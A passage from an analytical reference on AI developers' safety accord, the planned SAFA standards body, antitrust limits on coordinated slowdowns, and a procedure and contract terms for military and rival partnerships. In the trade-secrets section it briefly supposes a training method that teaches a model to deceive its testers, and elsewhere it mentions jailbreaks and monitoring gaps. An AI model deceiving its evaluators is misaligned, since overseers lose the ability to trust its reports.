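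The accord is voluntary. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the accord's 308 words include no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and argues that every signatory already did all four things it calls for. That is roughly right for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own promises on evaluators went further than the accord. The accord may still have helped keep OpenAI to its promise, because OpenAI cited it when announcing its assessors.

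The accord also says that the companies will "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that three of the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had already discussed a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

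Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's account of that report, gives more details. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, define what the companies' earlier promises require, and certify auditors. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an order. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

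SAFA could give developers the common tests they lack. But its reported design is closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care than to the nuclear industry's INPO, because no regulator would back it.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down by itself makes no such agreement, so Anthropic could stop training models tomorrow without breaking any antitrust law.

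If there is an agreement, a court considers what kind it is. Judges condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. They assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Sharing technical warnings usually raises little antitrust concern. If OpenAI tells Google about a jailbreak, both products improve and neither company learns what the other will charge or release. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing about computer security threats was unlikely to cause concern. A 2015 law, written to expire after ten years, exempted such sharing from antitrust claims. Exchanging prices, costs, release dates or plans for computing power is riskier,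 because rivals who know these things can stop competing without an explicit agreement. Sharing evidence about copiers is fairly safe because it doesn't reveal such information. Agreeing on which customers to refuse would be much riskier, since it could look like a boycott.

Courts generally tolerate joint safety standards if the process is open, the standard has a technical basis, and each company remains free to set its own prices and release its own products.

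Agreements to slow down carry the most antitrust risk. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other not to train a more powerful model before March, a court could treat that as a limit on output or quality, much as if two carmakers had agreed to delay a faster engine. Good motives might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a private group could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Amodei's argument for coordination comes close to that defence.

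The developers could distinguish their case by arguing that an agreed test, with each company free to release a model once it passes, makes the products safer and so benefits customers. An agreement on tests is therefore easier to defend than an agreement on release dates, even if both cause the same delay.

### The lawsuit, and the ways around the law

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers accept that any company may slow down alone, but object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption,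 which the law protects even when competitors ask together.

The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement seems weak, based on what is public. Four executives said on the same day that they shared a view, which is not the same as promising each other to act on it. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a product got worse. But the suit illustrates the risk, because private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and these companies have many millions of subscribers.

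Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem, writing that the government need not join the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They may have had different measures in mind. Altman could admit evaluators without consulting anyone, while Amodei also wanted rivals to discuss the pace of development.

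A waiver from the president or the Justice Department would not be enough, because it could rule out only lawsuits by the federal government. Subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's line about regular meetings might in practice work as the waiver Amodei wanted. Federal officials would certainly be embarrassed to prosecute companies for meetings the president had endorsed, but the line gives the companies little protection against anyone else. Even a generous court would be unlikely to read "standards and best practices" as permission to agree on a date.

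Several stronger routes exist. Congress could pass an exemption limited to named subjects, such as tests for biological weapons. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must approve and supervise the agreement, and many of the meetings would leave a public record.

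Congress could also have a federal agency supervise self-regulation by AI developers, as it did for stockbrokers. The Straits Times reports that SAFA, the planned standards body, is modeled on the body that oversees American brokers, which writes and enforces rules for its own members. That body can do so lawfully because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it under laws passed by Congress. SAFA, as reported, would have no such supervision.

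The simplest solution is for the government to set the pace by law. Companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other, and the law would also bind companies that refused to join one.

### Whether safety talks hide a cartel

Carmakers provide the best historical reason to be suspicious of cooperation among rivals. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the leading American manufacturers of using a seemingly public-spirited joint programme on pollution control to avoid competing in that area, delaying cleaner cars for years. They settled without admitting the charge.

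AI developers could similarly all agree on a weak test, and then none would gain by using a stricter one. Each would also save a great deal of money by slowing down if the others did too. AI Central reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the developers' safety campaign as a "moat" that would keep competitors out by raising compliance costs.

A rule can be sound even when it benefits the companies that support it. Careful utilities, for example, also gained when INPO made careless ones improve. But a company's interest in a rule is a good reason to check what the agreement forbids. Companies can still compete on safety under an agreement that sets a minimum standard, while one that sets a maximum, as the government said the carmakers' agreement did, protects the member that makes the least effort. A hidden bargain would also be harder to maintain if outsiders published what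 they found.

The accord supports the charge that developers' safety work is mostly publicity, because companies that had asked for binding rules signed something that required nearly nothing new. METR's reviews count against the charge, since a developer that only wanted good publicity would not have let METR report that its research was accelerating twofold or that its monitoring had gaps.

### Trade secrets

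Developers reasonably fear that cooperation will leak what makes their models better. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, for this reason. But the most valuable secrets are often the most relevant to risk. If a new training method makes a model twice as capable and also teaches it to deceive its testers, an honest report must mention the method, and any rival who reads the report will want to try the method.

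METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could in principle unintentionally carry an idea from one to the other. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period. Using a separate METR team for each company would also reduce this risk, but it would make it harder for METR to notice when both companies have the same problem.

Evaluators may also hesitate to offend the companies that choose and admit them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks it is doing something like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If a standards body or government agency chose the evaluators, a developer could no longer replace one it found too strict.

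Rival developers can limit the secrets they exchange. An evaluator can publicly report whether a model passed or failed without explaining how the company built it, as in the 2025 exercise. This protects the company's secrets, but readers must take more on trust. Anthropic's redactions had the same effect.

### Small and Chinese developers

The risk that large companies will write an industry's rules to suit themselves is an old one. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the antitrust laws applied. According to 李, some people in the industry have a similar worry about SAFA. Its first assessments would leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. If their models became capable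 enough, SAFA could later hold them to standards that their competitors had written.

Defenders of SAFA could reply that a start-up with a weak model has little to fear from a test for dangerous capabilities, and that leaving the start-up out saves it money. This holds if the threshold depends on what a model can do, but not if the rules demand an internal oversight team and a board committee, as the accord does, whatever the model's abilities. Small developers should also have a vote on the threshold before they reach it.

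Chinese developers are a harder case. Amodei wrote openly in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, and the Forum's members are sharing information partly to stop Chinese companies from copying them. The newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The paper speaks for the Chinese state, but it is correct that an agreement among American companies cannot slow anyone else. If the American companies paused for a year and a Chinese company did not, they would lose much of their lead and the world would still have the dangerous model.

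A lead gives American companies time to work on safety, and copying shortens that lead, so preventing copying may make a pause easier. But Chinese developers are unlikely to agree to restraints meant to keep them behind. Agreements on narrower dangers would be easier to reach, because a jailbreak that helps someone make a nerve agent threatens China as much as the United States.

Distrust has kept AI developers apart even when they were willing to help. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* reports that an open Chinese model was used to clean up after the July break-in. Nvidia then launched an alliance of 37 organisations to promote open models for defence, with that episode as its founding story. Neither the Chinese company that built the model nor OpenAI was a member.

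## Criteria and contract terms drawn from the cases

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a test for deciding which governments may use their models and for what. Neither has published a comparable test for working with a rival, apart from the vague conditions in OpenAI's Charter. The UN Guiding Principles are older and apply to any company with any partner. Both tests and the UN principles leave the decision to the company, but only the UN expects the company to explain it publicly.

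Combined with the cases, these texts support a procedure in five steps:

1. Exclude certain uses outright.
2. Check the record of the unit that will use the model, and who oversees it.
3. Compare joining with refusing.
4. Fix the terms.
5. Review the partnership, and leave if the partner breaks the terms.

### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI published its principles for national security work on 8 July 2026, four months after its agreement with the Pentagon. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says they cover its existing Pentagon work and future partnerships. The company held listening sessions with staff and hired David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give his own judgment.

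In the principles themselves, OpenAI rules out four kinds of use:

- mass domestic surveillance
- decisions with direct consequences for a person's rights, liberty or safety, without appropriate human judgment
- the use of force without appropriate human judgment
- helping a government commit atrocities, break the law or escape oversight

The surveillance ban protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, while the Pentagon contract protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". But the ban forbids only "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so a government could authorise a very large programme, add a few constraints and claim to comply.

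The principle on force is looser than OpenAI's promise in February that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI now writes that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". For example, an officer could send out drones to destroy any tank they find inside a ten-kilometre square during the next two hours. He would have chosen the type of target, the area and the duration, as OpenAI requires, so OpenAI might let a model pick each tank. The company promises to examine such systems more closely, and it describes the February restrictions as consistent with the principles. They can be, since a contract can be stricter than the principles require, but OpenAI could also sign a looser contract next time under the same principles.

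Under its principles for national security and police work, OpenAI judges a partner by its democratic governance, its respect for rights, the strength of its laws and oversight, and the risks of the particular project. An alliance with the United States is not enough. The partners OpenAI listed in July for cyber defence, which include Australia, Japan and Germany, are easy cases. The United Arab Emirates is a harder case, and the principles apply only partly to it because they do not cover MGX's purchase of OpenAI shares.

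OpenAI now tells the public less about who applies the test. OpenAI (2024) named its Product Policy and National Security teams as the leaders of a formal review of each proposed use, but in 2026 it promised only "a set process". It compares this process to the common law because each decision will guide later ones. Courts publish their decisions, so anyone can check whether judges treat similar cases alike, whereas OpenAI plans to share its precedents only inside the company.

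OpenAI has offered to help the bodies that oversee governments, because it does not think it should do the overseeing itself. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), the company promises them $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It will also test tools that show authorised reviewers what officials asked a model, what the model answered and which other software it used. In an investigation of a wrongful arrest, such a record might show an inspector general whether the model or the officer first named the suspect.

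That would be useful, but $5 million is only 2.5% of the maximum value of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. Only authorised officials will see the reviewers' findings, so OpenAI would not learn from them if a customer had broken its terms. The programme may improve public oversight, but it can't replace the developer's end-use monitoring.

### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) says that Anthropic may relax its rules for a government customer if the contract and the safeguards adequately limit the harm "in Anthropic's judgment". Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what legal powers the agency has, what safeguards exist, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces, and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic. The last criterion is sensible because a developer that can't see classified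 work depends heavily on what the customer tells it.

The policy does not accurately reflect the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon. Its only example of an exception is foreign intelligence analysis, and it keeps the bans on weapons and "malicious cyber operations". Yet military customers could already use Claude for offensive cyber operations in January 2026, and Anthropic had offered to drop all but two of its restrictions. The word "malicious" may leave room for lawful attacks on an enemy's networks, but the weapons ban is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's offer.

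The policy also applies only to models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's scale of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at the stricter Level 3 in May 2025, so outsiders cannot tell from the policy what rules a military customer would face with a model at that level. The policy does not name a team that makes the decision or provide a way to appeal it.

### The UN's test

A company applying the Guiding Principles also decides for itself, but the United Nations expects it to consult the people it may harm, or credible experts if it can't reach them, and to seek independent advice in complex cases. If the risks are severe, the company should formally report how it deals with them, without endangering anyone or revealing legitimate commercial secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet this standard by publishing how many government requests they considered, refused and restricted,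 without naming any classified project.

No court enforces the Principles directly. But the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has guidelines for companies, and people can bring complaints under them to government-run offices called National Contact Points. The guidelines use the same factors as the Principles and count state bodies as business partners, according to a complaint on the website of OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups.

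In September 2020 the US State Department recommended the UN's approach in guidance for companies selling products abroad that could help foreign governments spy on people. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2020) thought it would be most useful for sales that need no export licence. The guidance could have helped Microsoft question Unit 8200, but it did not cover sales to the Pentagon.

### Exclude certain uses outright

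A developer should decide which uses it would refuse at any price before any customer makes an offer. The forced returns of 1945 are the clearest support for this, because a firm rule against handing people over to persecution would have kept the returns out of Britain's bargain with Stalin.

The UN's interpretive guide to the Principles adds that a low probability does not offset a severe harm to human rights, especially one that nobody can undo. Companies often multiply the size of a harm by its probability, which can make a terrible outcome with a 1% chance look acceptable. The guide also tells companies to treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, which managers can't weigh against revenue.

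The list of prohibited acts should be short. It should describe the acts themselves, because a list that refers to laws or policies changes whenever the customer changes them. It might include tracking citizens in bulk, building a system to detain a persecuted minority, and operating weapons that choose human targets without anyone's approval.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models are unreliable. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog, adds an objection that would still apply to better models. Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot protesters or help a leader seize power, and leaders have to take that into account. A robotic force that always obeyed would remove this check. The post accepts that some autonomous weapons, such as a ship's missile defences, are already appropriate, which is a good reason to limit the exclusion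 to weapons that attack people.

A developer that announces its limits may give the government evidence for a supply-chain risk designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court found the Pentagon's fears reasonable partly because Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. But a developer that hides its limits behaves much more like the saboteur that Congress had in mind. Developers should still state their exclusions openly before signing, when the customer can easily choose another supplier.

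### Check the unit's record and its oversight

The Leahy law supports checking the particular unit that will use the model. Under the UN's similarly narrow approach, a company must assess the risk that its partner will harm people in connection with the company's own product, but it need not judge everything a government has done. A security force's record and training, the rule of law where it works, and any current tensions all matter.

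If a new partner has committed abuses before, the UN advises the company to ask whether it could prevent further abuses involving its product, and to secure enough leverage in the contract to do so. If the company could not prevent them, or if the risk is too high, going ahead would be "ill-advised".

A developer approached by an intelligence agency would first ask which unit wants the model, who commands that unit and how it will use the model. The developer would then look up the unit in court records, official inquiries and reports by journalists and human rights groups. It should also find out who outside the unit can inspect its work, and whether they have enough staff, security clearances and access. Oversight can weaken after signing, as it did when the State Department cut its human rights bureau in 2025, so the developer should repeat the oversight check at every renewal.

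An independent team that reports to the board and can stop the deal should control the vetting file. In Operation Paperclip, the agency that wanted the German scientists also handled their files, which gave it a conflict of interest. OpenAI's National Security team had the same conflict if it also sought the partnerships whose reviews it helped lead in 2024.

Vetting individual units is difficult when a licence covers a whole defence department, because nobody knows in advance which units will use the model. American officials have the same problem with ammunition that goes into a foreign army's general stocks. Resellers can also hide the customer. TechRadar, citing several OpenAI employees, reports that in 2023 OpenAI banned military use of its models, but the Pentagon used them through Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and did not apply the same ban. A developer should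 therefore name the permitted units in the contract and require resellers to apply the same limits and checks.

### Compare joining with refusing

Some partners will pass the first two checks and still be troubling. The following rule for such cases is this reference's own illustration, and no developer has adopted it:

**Join if (G − H) − r(G′ − H′) − C > 0**

G is the good that the partnership would do if the developer joined, and H is the harm. G′ and H′ are the good and harm if a replacement did the work instead, and r is the probability that a replacement would take the job. C is what the developer would lose in reputation, staff and independence by joining. G should exclude the developer's own revenue, because otherwise a large enough payment would justify almost any partnership.

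Suppose, for illustration, that G is 10, H is 8, G′ is 9, H′ is 12 and C is 3. The developer would do 2 units more good than harm, while the replacement would do 3 units more harm than good. By joining, the developer has a chance r of preventing that net harm, and that chance is worth 3r. Subtracting C gives a total of 2 + 3r − 3.

| Chance of replacement | Sum | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2 + 2.7 − 3 = 1.7 | Join |
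| 1/3 | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 | Neither is better |
| 0.2 | 2 + 0.6 − 3 = −0.4 | Refuse |

The alliance with Stalin supports making this comparison. Nobody else could have supplied the Red Army on the same scale, so r was close to zero, but the good of defeating Hitler was so great that the answer hardly depended on the other numbers. Project Maven is a harder case for it, because Google could guess in 2018 that another company would take over but had no reliable way to estimate how much harm that company would do. People still disagree about whether Google's departure led to deaths.

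The result depends heavily on the developer's opinion of its rivals. If the replacement were just as careful, with G′ at 10 and H′ at 8, the sum would be 2 − 2r − 3, which is negative at every value of r. The argument for joining in this example therefore holds only if the replacement would be worse. Most developers probably believe their rivals are less careful than they are, in which case some of them are wrong.

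The chance of replacement also depends on how the other suppliers reason. Suppose two other companies each have an independent 10% chance of accepting the contract. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so under the rule the developer should refuse. If both companies then hear the replacement argument and each becomes 50% likely to accept, that chance rises to 75%, and the developer should join. Because the developer is willing to join, the other companies then have the same reason to accept.

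Refusing is right for each supplier if they all expect the others to refuse (r is 0 and the sum is −1), and joining is right if they all expect the others to accept (r is 1 and the sum is 2). Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a shared refusal can be stable, but only while the suppliers trust each other to keep to it. An explicit agreement to refuse is also risky under antitrust law.

The Pentagon's case gives some evidence about r. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, notes that the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified systems by 1 May 2026. A developer considering the same work now should assume that r is close to 1, although Anthropic could not have been so sure in February.

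A developer's losses from joining an alliance are harder to estimate. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's Pentagon agreement. She thought surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". One resignation may matter little, or others may follow. Refusing can also bring benefits, such as the surge in public use of Claude after Anthropic refused. A developer that joins gives up these benefits, so they should be counted among its losses.

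A customer can manipulate the rule with threats. At r = 0.2 the sum is −0.4, so the developer should refuse. If the customer threatens a punishment worth 1 unit, refusing becomes worse for the developer, and its net loss from joining falls from 3 to 2. The sum rises to 0.6, and the rule now favours joining, although the work is no better than before. The developer should therefore do the calculation first without the threat. If the answer changes only because of the threat, the developer's board should know that it is considering a concession to coercion.

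Bernard Williams would reject the sum itself. It treats harm that the developer does and harm that a rival does as amounts of the same thing, which is what he objected to in the case of George the chemist. It also treats integrity as a quantity, by making it part of C. A developer with some sympathy for his view could give double weight to the harm that it does. Even at r = 0.9, the example would then give 10 − 16 + 2.7 − 3 = −6.3, and the developer would refuse. Williams would probably still object, because doubling a number does not explain why George should care about what he himself does.

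### Fix the terms

OpenAI's additions of 2 March extended the surveillance limit to purchased data, which is a reason to negotiate exact wording. Microsoft's contract with the Pentagon bypassed OpenAI's earlier ban on military use, so even a well-worded term may not bind the actual customer. The UN adds that a term gives little protection without evidence that the partner is willing and able to keep it.

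The table lists what a developer could ask for in a contract with a military or intelligence customer.

| Term | What to agree | The reason from the cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Name the units, tasks and kinds of data. List forbidden uses as acts, and bind resellers to the same list | Microsoft lacked a reliable account of what Unit 8200 was storing |
| Who interprets it | A small panel with security clearances, chosen by both sides, settles disputes | Under OpenAI's published clauses, the Pentagon can largely judge its own compliance |
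| Monitoring | The developer sees usage figures. A cleared auditor samples the work and reports whether it fits the terms | Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do |
| Reporting | The customer reports breaches by a set deadline. Cleared staff may alert a cleared executive | Secrecy law can stop engineers from telling their managers what they know |
| Change of law | Forbidden uses stay forbidden even if the law later allows them | OpenAI's weapons clause depends partly on policies that the Pentagon can rewrite |
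| Remedy | The customer suspends the unit, stops using the results and helps the people harmed | In a flexible Pentagon deal, a developer has only the remedies it negotiates |
| Exit | Either side may leave after listed breaches, with a fixed handover and no updates afterwards | Anthropic could not withdraw the copies of Claude that the Pentagon held |

Monitoring deserves the most effort, because a developer that never learns of a breach can't use the remedy or exit terms. A developer with little leverage should give up some publicity or a broader list of exclusions before it gives up monitoring.

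The customer is most likely to resist the term on interpretation. Anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten asked who would decide whether a use was lawful, and what OpenAI could do if it disagreed with the Pentagon. The published clauses answer neither question. In March, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon would convene a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and officials. It described the group as a place for dialogue and did not mention any power to settle disputes.

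The Pentagon would object that no outside panel should delay a military operation, and Emil Michael's example of drones attacking a ship shows why. The contract could let officers act at once in a defined emergency and have the panel review the decision within days. This rule would work for most disputes about weapons but would suit bulk surveillance poorly, since surveillance takes time to set up and can usually wait for review.

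A remedy should also reach the people harmed. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that contributed to an abuse should help put it right, while a company whose product was only linked to the abuse may choose whether to help. Neither OpenAI's principles nor Anthropic's policy provides for victims. People who don't know they are under surveillance can't complain about it, so the auditor would need the power to ask the panel for a remedy on their behalf.

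### Review the partnership and be ready to leave

The United Nations advises companies to reassess their risks periodically, before major decisions and whenever conditions change. For a developer, such changes could include a new commander, the outbreak of war, a much more capable model or a credible report of abuse. Before signing, the developer should write down the events that would make it leave, because after five years of working closely with a customer, its staff may be as reluctant to leave as George might have been to give up his job.

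Before leaving a partner, a company should use whatever leverage it has, which can include its share of the partner's business and the benefit to the partner's reputation. If that fails, the United Nations allows more patience when the relationship is "crucial", meaning that the company needs it and can't replace it. An agreement worth at most $200 million was hardly crucial to OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in March 2026, so it would have had little excuse for staying long with a partner that committed severe abuses.

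If a unit breaches the contract, a developer should suspend that unit first, unless the breach shows that the whole institution can't be trusted. Microsoft was able to do this with Unit 8200 by disabling particular services on its own servers without ending all its work for Israel.

This step is hardest to apply to Anthropic's case, because the UN's definition of a crucial relationship doesn't cover a partner that can punish a company for leaving. Anthropic won against one designation and lost against another, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

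A government also has powers that no procurement contract covers. Harris and Cho report that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Whatever the reason for those controls, similar measures could cost a developer far more than losing a contract would.

An exit right is most useful to a company that keeps enough other business to survive leaving. The contract could forbid the customer from penalising a lawful exit, but that promise would not bind other parts of the government and might not stop an official who invoked national security.

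### When the partner is a rival developer

The procedure needs different exclusions for a rival. The developer should refuse to discuss prices, customers and release dates, mainly because of antitrust law, and it should not share anything that would help the rival build a more dangerous model. It should also check whether the rival has kept confidences and honoured earlier agreements. A bad human rights record would matter if the rival planned to pass the shared information to an abusive government.

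The comparison between joining and refusing changes too. In the rule, r would become the chance that the other companies cooperate without the developer, and G′ and H′ would stand for what they achieve by themselves. A developer could be tempted to stay out and still benefit from the safety fixes the others find. If every company reasoned this way, r would fall towards zero, leaving no cooperation to benefit from. The danger here is that too few companies join, unlike with a military contract, where the danger is that too many suppliers accept.

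Reciprocity matters in information-sharing agreements, and exchanging information in small batches helps enforce it. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, has urged caution about what the United States could expect in return for information it shared with China, according to Broadband Breakfast. The same caution applies to companies. Two developers could agree to exchange ten jailbreaks each month. If one sends nothing in March, the other can stop in April, having sent only ten without return. A developer that shared its whole collection at once would have nothing left to withhold.

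Developers should give some warnings without requiring anything in return. If Anthropic discovers that a rival's model is helping someone make a nerve agent, it should tell the rival immediately, because the danger is to the public. Developers can still require strict reciprocity for test methods, staff time and other help that benefits them commercially.

Alliances with rivals also need different secrecy terms. A developer wants to see more of what a military customer does, but it has to let a rival check its promises without revealing how its models work. An outside evaluator can examine both companies and tell each only whether the other has kept the agreement. The purpose clause should limit the use of shared information to safety work, as INPO's members promise to do. A company that violates the clause should lose access to further information, and confidentiality should continue to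 bind both companies after either leaves.

An agreement to slow development would be the hardest to design. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by developers with government measures that make monitoring and coordination easier. Such an agreement needs both, because a developer that trusted a rival's false promise could lose its lead within months, and an agreement without legal authority could break antitrust law.

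Nobody would rely on an agreement that members could leave at any moment, but a long notice period would disadvantage honest members by keeping them bound after another member cheated. A member that suspected cheating could ask the evaluator to investigate within a few days, and could resume development if the evaluator confirmed the breach or the suspected company refused access.
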